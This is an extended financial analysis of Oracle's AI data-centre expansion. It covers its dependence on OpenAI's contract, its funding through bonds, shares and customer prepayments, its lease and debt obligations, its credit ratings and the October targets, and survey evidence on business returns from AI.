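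A stock-market listing could raise much more. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, Landymore reported. That is $21 billion more than OpenAI's average yearly payments to Oracle. But OpenAI has delayed its own listing until 2027. In a memo, its president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal ahead of the listing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). The phrase suggests that revenue counts for more the sooner it arrives.

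OpenAI can probably pay what it owes Oracle over the next year or so, while the bills are still fairly small and it can sell shares at a very high valuation. The later payments are much less certain. If OpenAI's growth slowed, it would have less revenue and investors would be less willing to cover its losses, just as its bills from Oracle were rising.

### What if OpenAI stopped paying?

Some investors think that a failure at OpenAI would ruin Oracle's plan, and the arithmetic supports them. Oracle's FY30 revenue target is at least $225 billion, and OpenAI's average payment of $60 billion would be 27% of that. If Oracle hit the rest of the target, its revenue would still be more than twice what it was in FY26, but it would have built data centers and taken on leases for revenue that never came.

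Oracle replies that computing power is scarce and it could rent the machines to somebody else. It had almost no idle GPUs in the summer of 2026, and customers renewed contracts for old ones at higher prices.

We can test this with the $60 billion project from Oracle's example. Suppose the customer leaves after two years and the machines sit empty for six months. Oracle keeps paying for the site, then finds a new tenant for the remaining three and a half years:

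| What the new tenant pays | Profit over six years, before interest | Yearly return before interest and tax |
|---|---|---|
| No change: the first customer stays | $21 billion | 20% |
| The original price | $16 billion | 16% |
| 80% of the original price | $9 billion | 10% |
| 50% of the original price | −$1 billion | −2% |
| Nothing, because there is no new tenant | −$19 billion | Oracle loses most of its investment |

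If Oracle lost its customer, went six months without a new one and then cut the price by a fifth, the project would still earn more than the interest on a 6% loan. Oracle would recover its investment, before interest, as long as the new tenant paid at least about 54% of the original price.

The price would depend on why OpenAI had failed. If it lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might want to take over a finished data center. Customers do seem to move between AI developers. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter while Anthropic's growth slowed, and then OpenAI stalled. Oracle's argument about scarcity is convincing if OpenAI fails because its customers moved to competitors.

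If OpenAI failed because people weren't willing to pay enough for AI, its rivals would be cutting back too, and other cloud companies would have spare GPUs. The last two rows of the table would then apply. The 2026 renewals wouldn't show what to expect, because Oracle made them during a shortage.

The effect on Oracle would also depend on when OpenAI ran into trouble. Oracle buys equipment late in the process and hasn't yet bought most of what the OpenAI contract will require. It also says it can adjust the timing of discretionary spending. If the trouble came in 2027, Oracle could cancel or redirect many purchases, though it would still have its leases. If it came in 2029, Oracle would have far more equipment to find customers for.

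If OpenAI weakened, it would probably keep the machines it was using and ask Oracle for a smaller contract or more time, rather than default completely, because it needs computing power to earn revenue. Oracle might agree, since a customer that pays for two thirds of its contract is better than one in bankruptcy. If the contract shrank by $100 billion, Oracle's backlog would fall to about $564 billion, slightly more than it reported in March 2026. Oracle would struggle to meet its plan for FY30, but most of the machines already running would still have a paying customer.

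### Oracle's forecast for the autumn

Oracle forecast that total revenue would grow 30% to 34% in the quarter from September to November 2026 (Q2 FY27), to between $20.9 billion and $21.5 billion. It expected cloud revenue to grow 65% to 71% in US dollars, to between $13.2 billion and $13.6 billion. If cloud applications keep growing at about 10%, infrastructure revenue would be roughly $8.9 billion to $9.4 billion.

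Even then, Oracle would need about $11.5 billion of infrastructure revenue in each of the last two quarters of the fiscal year to reach $90 billion in total revenue. Oracle plans to publish the autumn results on 14 December 2026. Infrastructure revenue well below $8.9 billion would suggest that the machines it delivered over the summer took longer to start generating revenue than it had expected.

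## Who supplies the money, and can Oracle carry the debt?

Customers pay Oracle over five or six years, but Oracle usually has to buy the servers before the first payment arrives. Even a project that returns 20% a year needs funding for its first three years or so. Oracle has raised that money from lenders, shareholders and, more recently, customers. It also depends on landlords, many of whom borrow to put up the buildings and count on Oracle's rent to repay the loans.

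### Bonds, preferred stock and new shares

In February 2026, Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion over the calendar year, and it raised $30 billion within days. Of that, $25 billion came from investment-grade bonds, a form of loan that investors can trade. The bonds have fixed interest rates ranging from 4.55% for three-year bonds to 6.85% for forty-year bonds, according to the annual report Oracle filed in June. The average is about 5.8%, close to the 6% we assumed for the $60 billion project, so Oracle pays about $1.45 billion a year in interest on these bonds.

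The other $5 billion came from mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend of 6.5% and automatically converts into ordinary shares in January 2029. For each $100,000 of preferred stock, holders will get $100,000 of ordinary shares if Oracle's share price is then between $160 and $200. Below $160 they will get about 625 shares and take a loss, and above $200 they will get about 500 shares and part of the gain. Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion in cash, which is why rating agencies prefer it to another $5 billion of bonds.

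Oracle wanted to raise the last $20 billion through an at-the-market program, in which a company sells new shares in small lots at the going price. It had sold none by the end of May, then sold the full $20 billion between June and August (Oracle, 2026). The timing was unlucky, because the shares had dropped to $129 by 4 August, according to Ranganathan's Reuters analysis, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. At prices between $130 and $200, selling $20 billion of stock adds 3.5% to 5.3% to the number of shares outstanding in June. That is a fairly small dilution for existing shareholders, and the sale helped raise Oracle's equity from $43 billion to $67 billion in three months.

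In June, Oracle planned to raise $40 billion in FY27, half of it through this share sale. The other half was also consistent with Oracle's March promise to sell no more bonds in 2026, because FY27 runs until May 2027 and Oracle repeated in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

On 2 November 2026 the rating agency Moody's rated $10 billion of notes that Oracle planned to sell, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Companies usually sell notes within days of such a rating. If Oracle did, it raised $60 billion in calendar 2026, above the $50 billion limit that Kehring had defended in March. An extra $10 billion won't decide Oracle's future, but investors have good reason to treat its funding limits as plans that may change.

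### Where the money went

Oracle's spending has grown faster than its funding. The September release gives the cash flows for five quarters:

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Net cash capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 FY26 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 | 6.5 |
| Q2 FY26 | 2.1 | 12.0 | −10.0 | 12.8 |
| Q3 FY26 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 | 17.2 |
| Q4 FY26 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 | 11.2 |
| FY26 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | 47.7 |
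| Q1 FY27 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 18.0 |

The last column, net cash capex, is Oracle's own measure. It starts with capex, subtracts what customers paid in advance for equipment, and adjusts for short-term credit from the manufacturers that build Oracle's servers. Net cash capex falls when a manufacturer lets Oracle pay later and rises when Oracle settles the bill. That is why it was higher than capex in Q2 FY26.

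Oracle forecast capex of $50 billion for FY26 and spent $55.7 billion. Its net capex was $47.7 billion, so the overrun increased the cash it had to find by less than $5.7 billion. But $3.3 billion of the $8 billion difference between the two measures was supplier credit, which Oracle has to repay.

Oracle forecast FY27 capex of $90 billion to $95 billion, or about $70 billion net. It spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter, at least 30% of the gross forecast. To stay within the forecast, it would have to cut its spending to an average of $21 billion to $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. If it exceeded the forecast by 11% again, capex would be at least $100 billion.

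S&P Global Ratings, another large rating agency, had expected $60 billion of spending for FY27 until it spoke to Oracle. Rising component prices and new contracts explained most of the increase, according to a summary of S&P's July report by PPC Land, a marketing news site. S&P said it was routinely "playing catch up" with Oracle's spending forecasts (quoted in Koharki, 2026, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*). New contracts are a good reason to spend more, and higher component prices are acceptable if Oracle can pass them on to customers, as Magouyrk says it can, but either way Oracle needs the cash up front.

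### When customers pay for the chips

Two kinds of contract reduce the cash Oracle has to raise. To see how, we can change the terms of the $60 billion project, in which Oracle spends about $25 billion on equipment and collects $10 billion a year for six years.

Suppose the customer pays $25 billion of the price in advance. Oracle buys the equipment with this money and owns it, so the purchase still counts as capex. Oracle also records $25 billion of deferred revenue, a liability that shrinks as Oracle provides the service. The customer pays the other $35 billion over six years, or $5.8 billion a year. After $2.2 billion a year in site costs, Oracle has about $3.6 billion left, compared with $7.8 billion in the original example.

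Oracle makes the same $21 billion total profit but hardly has to borrow. A real customer would want a discount for paying early, and that discount would be Oracle's financing cost. Later years also bring in much less cash, since Oracle has already received and spent part of the revenue.

If the customer brings its own GPUs, Oracle's capex doesn't include the chips. Oracle supplies the building, power, networks and staff, and charges for those. The customer loses money if the chips become obsolete early, and it can presumably take them away when the contract ends.

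| | Ordinary contract | Customer prepays | Customer brings the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the money for the chips | Oracle | Customer | Customer |
| Who owns them | Oracle | Oracle | Customer |
| Are they in Oracle's capex? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who loses if they become obsolete during the contract | Customer, as long as it keeps paying | Customer, which has already paid | Customer |
| What Oracle still owes | Rent, power and any loan for the chips | Rent, power and the computing the customer has paid for | Rent and power |

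Oracle owes rent in all three cases. Under the new contracts it loses far less if a customer fails, because it has spent little of its own money on the chips. It could still end up with an empty building, and if the customer owned the GPUs, Oracle would have none to rent to anyone else.

Oracle had signed more than $29 billion of these contracts between the December and March calls. In June it put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. The first figure is the value of whole contracts, while the second covers only hardware. Oracle doesn't have to finance that hardware, which would equip about 3 gigawatts at $25 billion of equipment per gigawatt.

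OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract before Oracle began offering the new terms, so Oracle presumably has to buy most of the equipment for it. Customers that can pay billions of dollars in advance tend to have strong finances, but OpenAI was losing $13.5 billion a quarter. Oracle may therefore be risking its own money mainly on the customer most likely to run short of cash.

Prepayments also raise Oracle's reported gross and operating margins. When a customer pays long in advance, accounting rules treat part of the deal as a loan from the customer. Suppose a customer pays $1 billion upfront for five years of service and the interest rate is 6%. Oracle records about $237 million of revenue each year, or $1.19 billion in total, along with $187 million of interest expense. Profit before tax over the five years is the same as if Oracle had recorded $1 billion of revenue and no interest. But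 gross and operating margins are higher, because neither counts interest expense. The interest was immaterial in FY26, according to the annual report, but it will grow with the prepayments.

### Minus $5.4 billion or minus $16.8 billion?

Oracle's operating cash flow of $23.1 billion in Q1 FY27 was a record and almost three times the figure a year earlier. But $11.4 billion of it was customer prepayments for equipment. Without them, operating cash flow would have been $11.7 billion, and free cash flow would have been minus $16.8 billion instead of the reported minus $5.4 billion.

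There is a good argument for leaving the prepayments out. Oracle got the money for computing it hasn't delivered yet, and it will have to pay for power, rent and staff later without collecting that cash again. Oracle itself accounts for the money partly as a loan. If a bank had lent Oracle the $11.4 billion, it would not have counted as cash from operations, and Oracle would have reported minus $16.8 billion.

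The argument against this adjustment is that it removes the customers' money but still counts the cost of the equipment they paid for. If we also take $11.4 billion out of capex, assuming Oracle spent all of the prepayments on equipment that quarter, free cash flow is minus $5.4 billion again. A prepayment is also safer for Oracle than a bank loan, because Oracle settles it by running a data center and doesn't have to find billions of dollars on a fixed date.

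Minus $5.4 billion is roughly what Oracle had to find from lenders, shareholders and its own savings that quarter. Minus $16.8 billion is a better guide to how far the business was from paying for its own construction, and to what might happen if customers stopped prepaying. It is also the better figure for comparing Q1 FY27 with Q3 FY26, because Oracle received no such prepayments in Q3. On that basis the shortfall grew from $11.5 billion to $16.8 billion, although the reported shortfall fell by about half.

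Another reason the first quarter looks better than usual is that Oracle sends out many yearly support bills then. Its other deferred revenue rose by $4.0 billion in the quarter. In the first quarter of FY26 it rose by $2.55 billion, but the increase for the full year was only $50 million because Oracle spent the remaining quarters delivering what customers had paid for. Most of the $4.0 billion will probably reverse in the same way.

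### How much does Oracle owe?

Published figures for Oracle's debt in 2026 differ by more than $20 billion, mostly because of dates and definitions:

| Debt | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $106 billion | December 2025 | Total debt before the February bonds |
| $129.5 billion | 31 May 2026 | Bonds, bank loans and short-term notes |
| $117 billion | July 2026 | Only the bonds in a Bloomberg index |
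| $125.3 billion | 31 August 2026 | Bonds, bank loans and short-term notes, after repayments over the summer |

Fortune took the first figure from Bloomberg data. The third comes from *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reported that only Amazon had more bonds in the index among non-financial companies. An index like this leaves out bank loans, floating-rate notes and bonds that mature within a year. Subtracting these from the debt in Oracle's annual report leaves $117 billion, so the figures agree.

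Oracle can easily pay the interest on this debt for now. Interest cost $1.43 billion in Q1 FY27, up 55% from a year earlier, and operating income was $6.73 billion. The company's $10 billion credit line, which it had not used by the end of May, requires its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) to be at least three times its net interest. We calculate that EBITDA was nearly eight times net interest in FY26.

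The repayments are also well spread out. Of the $130 billion in principal Oracle owed at the end of May, $7.2 billion was due in FY27 and $10.1 billion in FY28, while 69% was due after FY31. Most of the bonds have fixed rates, so a worse credit rating wouldn't raise the interest Oracle pays on them. But as old bonds mature, Oracle will have to replace them with debt at higher rates. In March, for example, it repaid $2.75 billion of bonds on which it had paid 1.65% a year.

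Oracle's lease commitments are larger than its debt. Its balance sheet in May included about $38 billion of lease liabilities for buildings it was already using. Oracle had also signed another $260 billion of leases that had not started, nearly all for data centers. Accounting rules keep such leases off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. Most of these leases start between the summer of 2026 and FY29 and last 15 to 19 years.

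Spread over 17 years, $260 billion is about $15 billion a year, compared with operating lease costs of $2.8 billion in FY26. Payments due years from now are worth less today, so at the 5.7% rate Oracle applies to its existing leases, the $260 billion is equivalent to a debt of about $165 billion. Including that amount would bring Oracle's total debt to more than twice the value of its bonds and loans.

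Whether we should count the leases as debt depends on the customers. As long as a customer pays $10 billion a year for a gigawatt, the rent is an ordinary running cost, already included in the 20% return. It becomes a debt problem when the customer leaves or its contract ends. If every building had a six-year customer contract and a 17-year lease, roughly $170 billion of the $260 billion in rent would fall due after the customer contracts expired. Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst who covers Oracle, told Ranganathan that this mismatch was an "absolutely key risk."

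A building with a large power supply may well keep its value better than the chips inside it, particularly if power remains scarce. Oracle could also profit from the rents it agreed to in 2025 if rents later rise. But it can't sell a building it leases, and David Gonzales of Moody's noted that it can't pledge one to a lender either. Leasing therefore saves money at the start but leaves Oracle with fewer ways to raise cash if it gets into trouble.

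In a rough worst case, Oracle would have to cover its new obligations with the operating cash flow it had before most of the boom, which was $20.8 billion in FY25. Subtracting $15 billion of rent and the increase in interest since then would leave about $3 billion. That is less than half of what Oracle spent on equipment in FY24, so nothing would be left for dividends, which cost $5.8 billion in FY26, or for maturing bonds. Oracle could probably pay its rent and interest for a while even if every new data center stood empty, but it would have to cut its dividend and repay old debt with new loans when lenders would be least willing to provide them.

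That case is extreme, because some of the customers are rich companies such as Meta, and Oracle could find other tenants for at least some of the space. If only OpenAI's half of the business disappeared, the other half would still bring in a lot of cash, so Oracle would be in difficulty but unlikely to fail quickly.

### What the rating agencies and bond investors think

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. In S&P's system, BBB− is the lowest investment grade, and anything below it is speculative, or "junk." Many pension funds and insurers have rules that limit how much junk they can own. A company that loses its investment-grade rating is called a fallen angel, and its bonds often drop in price as those investors sell.

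| Agency | Rating in 2026 | Notches above junk | What the agency has warned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB−, cut from BBB on 9 July; stable outlook | 1 | Leverage staying above 4.5; no path to positive free cash flow by FY29 |
| Moody's | Baa2, affirmed on 2 November; negative outlook | 2 | Leverage temporarily approaching 5 |
| Fitch | BBB, as of August | 2 | Leverage staying above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included |

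Leverage here is debt divided by a year's EBITDA. Each agency calculates it differently, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable. Using Oracle's reported figures, Ranganathan put leverage at 4.3 in May, while Chang's figure was 3.6. We also get 3.6 if we add existing leases to the debt, subtract Oracle's cash, and add stock-based pay and rent back to its profit. PPC Land says S&P also adds the $260 billion of future leases to Oracle's debt. S&P can't have included all of them in the ratio for May, because the ratio would then have been above 10.

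Chang expected leverage to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA over the following two years, just below the 4.5 at which S&P might downgrade Oracle again. For a company with $40 billion of EBITDA, that 0.1 difference is $4 billion of debt, and Oracle's capex exceeded its forecast by $5.7 billion in FY26 alone. But S&P said leverage would have to stay above 4.5, so one bad quarter shouldn't trigger a downgrade.

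S&P attributed the July downgrade partly to changes in Oracle's business. Cloud infrastructure made up 27% of revenue in FY26, and the agency expected it to approach 60% by FY28. Oracle would then depend less on annual software support renewals and more on a capital-intensive business with strong competitors. S&P argued that a downturn would hurt Oracle more than its rivals, because Oracle rents out most of its capacity, while its rivals use much of theirs themselves and have more money to get through a downturn.

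The agency admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. It kept the company at investment grade because it expected Oracle to collect a lot of cash in years three to five of its contracts. That timing is consistent with the $60 billion project, in which Oracle gets its money back after about 40 months.

Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, thinks S&P was too generous. He quotes a 13 July conference call in which S&P called Oracle and SpaceX "no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and said Oracle's credit metrics were not at investment-grade level at the time. S&P also called Oracle a "show me" story. Koharki doesn't object to agencies giving a company time to prove its business model, but he argues that the numbers also have to make sense.

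His criticism is reasonable, although a rating is supposed to be a forecast, so S&P should look beyond the worst year of a construction program. His objection to S&P's interest forecast is weaker. S&P expects Oracle's debt to grow by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%, which he says is possible only if interest rates fall substantially. But debt is measured at the end of the year, while interest builds up over the year, so money borrowed late in the year counts fully toward the debt but adds little to that year's interest. If S&P's debt figure includes leases, part of the financing cost may also be recorded as rent rather than interest. These effects may not explain the whole gap, but they make it much less surprising.

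Koharki also says that S&P expects Oracle to have positive free cash flow in 2028, but other accounts of the same July forecast conflict with this. PPC Land reports a deficit of almost $42 billion in FY27 and a return to positive cash flow by FY29, while BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, reports a deficit of about $25 billion for FY28. These two accounts are consistent with each other, so S&P's forecast is probably for FY29.

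Bond investors were more worried than the agencies. Ranganathan reported in August that yields on Oracle's bonds had risen to between 7% and 8%, levels more typical of junk bonds, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet and Amazon. If Oracle had to pay 8% instead of 6% on the $25 billion loan in our example, the project's profit over six years would fall by about $1.8 billion, to about $14 billion. Expensive debt alone therefore wouldn't make a good project unprofitable.

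Insurance against an Oracle default had also become expensive. In a five-year credit default swap, the buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The fee for Oracle reached 2.15% of the insured amount, the highest in 18 years, compared with around 0.8% for other large cloud companies. If we assume lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that fee implies about a one-in-six chance that Oracle defaults within five years. The true odds were probably lower, because sellers want a profit for taking the risk. These prices are also from before Oracle reported its summer results or published its October plan.

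Lenders and shareholders have good reason to judge Oracle differently, because a bondholder gets only the agreed interest however well the data centers do. Brad Briner, who oversees retirement money as North Carolina's state treasurer, told Reuters that bond investors "get the downside risks but don't get as much upside." Their views are therefore better evidence of whether Oracle might fail than of how much it might earn. Not all bond investors were pessimistic. David Brown of Neuberger, which owns Oracle bonds, called the company's balance sheet the most strained in the sector but thought it would manage its debts to stay investment grade.

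Oracle isn't the only company spending more on AI than it generates in cash. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 across the six largest builders (Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX). But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft owed less than one year's EBITDA.

### What another downgrade would do

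Oracle's loan contracts limit how much a lower credit rating would directly cost it. The interest rate on its $10 billion credit line can rise by at most about 0.6 percentage points as its rating falls, which would cost $62.5 million a year if Oracle had borrowed the full amount. But Oracle would have to pay more interest on new bonds, and it might not be able to sell as many.

Oracle's landlords could be a bigger problem. The company behind its Michigan campus issued $14 billion of debt whose terms depend on Oracle's credit rating. Oracle warned in June that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data-center leases. A developer that can't borrow cheaply against Oracle's promise to pay rent may ask for higher rent or build for someone else.

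In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data center for OpenAI because of Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt. Either way, Oracle's construction plans depend partly on financial firms that can withdraw before signing.

Utilities also care about Oracle's credit rating, because they may build expensive power lines and plants for a single customer. Weeks before the S&P downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data-center operators served by We Energies, the utility for Oracle's planned site in the state, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). So a weaker rating may make it harder for Oracle to get electricity as well as money.

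### The October targets

On 28 October Maxson forecast that Oracle's free cash flow would turn positive late in FY28 and reach $30 billion in FY29, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026). Analysts had expected it to be negative in FY29. Oracle also said it would limit new fundraising to $20 billion through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt, and kept its FY30 revenue target of at least $225 billion.

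The $20 billion equals what was left of June's $40 billion plan after the share sale. Oracle now plans to replace half of the remaining borrowing with shares, and promises to raise no more money for three and a half years. The $10 billion of notes that Moody's rated five days later would use up all the debt the new plan allows. Oracle must also repay about $26 billion of existing debt over those three and a half years. The limit on new money presumably still allows Oracle to refinance this debt with new bonds, because otherwise the plan would be much harder to carry out.

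The plan doesn't work with the forecast S&P made in July. Here is the cash Oracle would have and need from September 2026 to May 2028, if it replaced all maturing debt:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of August 2026 | 37 |
| New shares and debt under the limit | 20 |
| Total available | 57 |
| Rest of the FY27 deficit | 37 |
| FY28 deficit | 25 |
| Dividends | 11 |
| Total needed | 73 |

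Oracle would be $16 billion short even after spending all its cash. To keep $10 billion for emergencies, it would have to beat S&P's forecast by $26 billion. This is possible, since the first-quarter deficit was only about half the quarterly average that the forecast implies. But as we saw, prepayments and yearly support bills made that quarter look better than a typical one.

Oracle says that customer prepayments, customer-supplied hardware and vendor financing will help cover the gap. Vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later, is a kind of borrowing even if Oracle doesn't count it toward the $20 billion. Investors checking whether Oracle has kept to its limit should therefore look at what it owes its suppliers as well as its bonds.

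The plan also depends on fast construction. Maxson said Oracle would add 7 gigawatts in the next couple of years and have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of FY28. That works out to 1 gigawatt a quarter from September 2026, compared with the record of 850 megawatts set over the summer. If construction were delayed, Oracle would collect less cash from customers while still paying for equipment it had already ordered.

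The FY29 target is a bigger test, and we can estimate how much Oracle could spend on equipment that year and still meet it. Under the October 2025 plan, infrastructure would bring in $129 billion in FY29, and Oracle's other businesses would add about $50 billion at their current size, for a total of roughly $180 billion:

| FY29, rough estimate | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating profit, at 40% of $180 billion in revenue | 72 |
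| Depreciation, which doesn't use cash | +40 |
| Interest and tax | −17 |
| Revenue for which customers paid in earlier years | −7 |
| Operating cash flow before new prepayments | 88 |
| Free cash flow target | −30 |
| Left for equipment, after new prepayments | 58 |

The figures for depreciation and old prepayments are guesses, so the estimate could easily be off by $10 billion. But it implies that Oracle has to spend less of its own cash on equipment in FY29 than the $70 billion forecast for FY27, while its revenue doubles.

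Oracle also has to keep growing. The October 2025 plan has infrastructure revenue rising by another $37 billion in FY30. At $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, this takes 3.7 gigawatts, and at $25 billion per gigawatt the equipment costs about $92 billion. Oracle would have to buy much of it in FY29. With $58 billion of its own to spend, it would need customers or suppliers to pay for more than a third. In the FY27 forecast, prepayments and timing effects cover roughly a quarter of capex.

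Customers who bring their own GPUs would solve the cash problem but make the revenue target harder to reach, because Oracle would earn about $3.4 billion a year from each of their gigawatts instead of $10 billion. Yearly revenue would be about $13 billion lower if 2 of the 10 gigawatts were on these terms. Prepayments suit the plan better because they don't reduce revenue, but Oracle can't count on the same money again in later years.

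Oracle could also make free cash flow positive by building less. If it stopped buying equipment in 2028, it would soon have a lot of cash from the machines it already owned, as long as its customers kept paying. Positive free cash flow in FY29 would show that Oracle could carry its debt, but it would be strong evidence that the data centers pay only if revenue were still on course for $225 billion. If free cash flow were $30 billion a year and about $6 billion of that went to dividends, Oracle would need a little over five years to pay off the $125 billion it owed in August. By then, many of the first large AI contracts would be up for renewal.

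## Do the businesses that use AI get their money back?

Oracle rents its biggest AI data centers to developers like OpenAI, which sell the use of their models to businesses and consumers. Whether the developers renew with Oracle will depend largely on whether those buyers keep paying. A consumer may keep paying $20 a month for a chatbot because it's useful or fun, but a business usually wants to earn its money back.

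### One dollar, from a bank to Oracle

Suppose a bank pays a developer $1 for using its model, and the developer spends half of that on computing from Oracle. Based on the costs in Oracle's $60 billion example, Oracle spends about 21 of its 50 cents on servers and chips, and 11 cents on land, building and power. It keeps about 18 cents before interest, tax and overhead.

In practice, a developer like OpenAI also relies on money from investors. If the bank cut its payment to 80 cents, OpenAI could still pay Oracle in full by raising another 20 cents.

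If AI disappointed businesses, Oracle would therefore feel the effects late. The developer would notice within months, as customers used its models less or canceled subscriptions. It would then rent new capacity more cautiously, so Oracle would sign fewer contracts and get lower prices for GPUs that came up for renewal. Revenue from existing contracts would fall last, once a developer missed a payment or asked for easier terms. In late 2026 the only warning sign came from a developer, OpenAI, whose revenue had been flat for two months.

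We estimated that OpenAI might need revenue of $240 billion a year to pay Oracle, the equivalent of 400 million people each paying $50 a month. Few consumers pay that much, so employers would probably have to pay a large part of that revenue.

### What Gartner counted

Computer Weekly doubts that businesses will keep paying for AI, citing a Gartner analysis of hundreds of uses. The magazine reports that 55% of AI agent deployments fell short on return, 40% had solid results, and 5% brought a "transformational" return, such as a new source of revenue. Gartner analyst Roberta Cozza told the magazine that the transformational cases were rare and that Gartner was trying to understand why they had worked.

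Gartner doesn't appear to have published how it chose or graded the cases. The figures may have come from its client database, which Gartner (2025) described as holding more than 500 use cases and 380 case studies. Gartner's *Mastering Agentic AI* (2026), a separate analysis, compared 107 publicly available examples. Companies prefer to publicize their successes, so if the 55% came from similar public examples, the true share of disappointments is probably higher.

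"Falling short" could also describe a project that made money but less than its managers had promised. And the percentages count deployments, not dollars, although a few very good projects can pay for a lot of bad ones. Suppose companies set up 100 AI projects for $1 million each. If 55 of them return half their cost, 40 return $1.5 million each and the best five return $10 million each, the companies make an overall profit of 38%, even though most of the projects lost money. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

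| Change to the example | Overall profit |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| The best five return only $3 million each | 2.5% |
| The 55 weak projects cost $2 million each and still return half of it | 6% |
| The best five return $3 million each, but the weak projects return 90% of their cost | 25% |

Gartner's percentages fit every row, so they can't tell us whether businesses as a group are getting their money back.

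There is some evidence that the gains are concentrated in a few companies. The consulting firm Bain (2025) credits AI with raising EBITDA by 10% to 25% at technologically advanced companies in 2023 and 2024, while most others were still experimenting a year later. The advanced companies were probably well run already, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

The Gartner analysis is also a snapshot from early 2026. An agent that failed with 2025 models might work with newer ones, and someone would have to repeat the analysis a year later to find out whether returns were improving.

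### Success rates from 3% to 81%

Other published success rates for AI in business run from 3% to 81%, and both of those figures come from Gartner.

The 81% comes from a Gartner (2026) survey of 1,303 people, published in September. CIO Dive reported that it is the share of AI initiatives with positive returns at companies that constantly track their returns, manage their projects as a portfolio and discontinue the weak ones. Discontinuing weak projects may by itself raise the success rate, if companies then stop counting them. TechInformed pointed out that Gartner didn't say how large a gain had to be to count as positive. Even for managing equipment and its costs, the IT use of AI with the best record, only 40% of respondents reported a positive return, so the typical company is doing much worse than 81%.

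The 3% figure is from October. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) describes it as the share of organizations that have met their goals for productivity and savings. *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (TechSpot, 2026) describes it as the share whose productivity gains have led to lower costs. Either standard is hard to meet because AI mostly saves time, and saved time doesn't reduce costs on its own. If 1,000 employees each save two hours a week and their time costs $50 an hour, the company can claim a benefit of about $5 million a year. But it still pays the same salaries, so it gains nothing unless those employees do something valuable with the time or it employs fewer people.

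Some success stories have this problem too. Gartner cites an industrial services company whose AI system for ordering parts returned $3 million a year and saved technicians 90,000 hours. That comes to about $33 an hour, roughly what a technician might earn, so the $3 million may just be the value of those hours. If so, we don't know how much of it reached the company's profits.

*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey of 2,005 executives by Genpact, a business services firm. The executives reported that, on average, 49% of the AI initiatives their companies had funded over two years delivered the expected value. The most common obstacle, which 46% of the executives mentioned, was putting the saved time to use. Only 15% said their organizations had fully connected AI spending to specific effects on profit. Genpact has a commercial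 interest in this subject, and the executives were judging their own projects, so 49% is probably too high.

Layoffs don't seem to improve the returns on AI. Gartner (2026) found that about 80% of organizations trying out or using highly automated operations had cut staff, but those with good returns had done so about as often as those with poor ones. This suggests that the better returns came from something else, though it doesn't prove that layoffs never save money, since companies in trouble may cut more jobs for other reasons.

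IT departments, which should be good at using software, have struggled as well. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and found that 28% of AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% were in between. A CIO.com article, *AI often doesn’t deliver ROI for IT departments either* (2026), calls this an improvement on a 2025 finding by MIT that 95% of generative AI projects had no measurable financial return. But the two figures can't show a trend because they measure different things. A project can have a measurable return and still disappoint, or meet modest expectations without anybody measuring its effect on profit.

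The surveys all show that many projects disappoint, including at companies that chose to invest in AI. But they mostly record managers' opinions, which may be too favorable or too harsh. John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, told The National CIO Review that most companies don't have a performance measure that would show the improvements AI brings. Without one, a company can't prove whether AI is paying off.

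### Why businesses keep spending

In Gartner's September survey, 85% planned to spend more on AI. That can be rational despite the 3%, because much of the spending is small compared with salaries. A $30 monthly subscription for an employee whose time costs $50 an hour is worth buying if it saves 36 minutes of useful work a month, which few managers would bother to measure.

Many companies are also still early in adopting AI. Gartner (2026) found that four in five organizations had deployed AI, up from two in five in 2024, but only 22% in the September survey had scaled it up. Estimates for agents vary more. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* says 17% of organizations have deployed them, while 79% of the executives in Genpact's survey reported agents in production. Genpact's figure would include a large company with a single agent checking invoices, and its survey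 was probably done later and among companies that use more technology.

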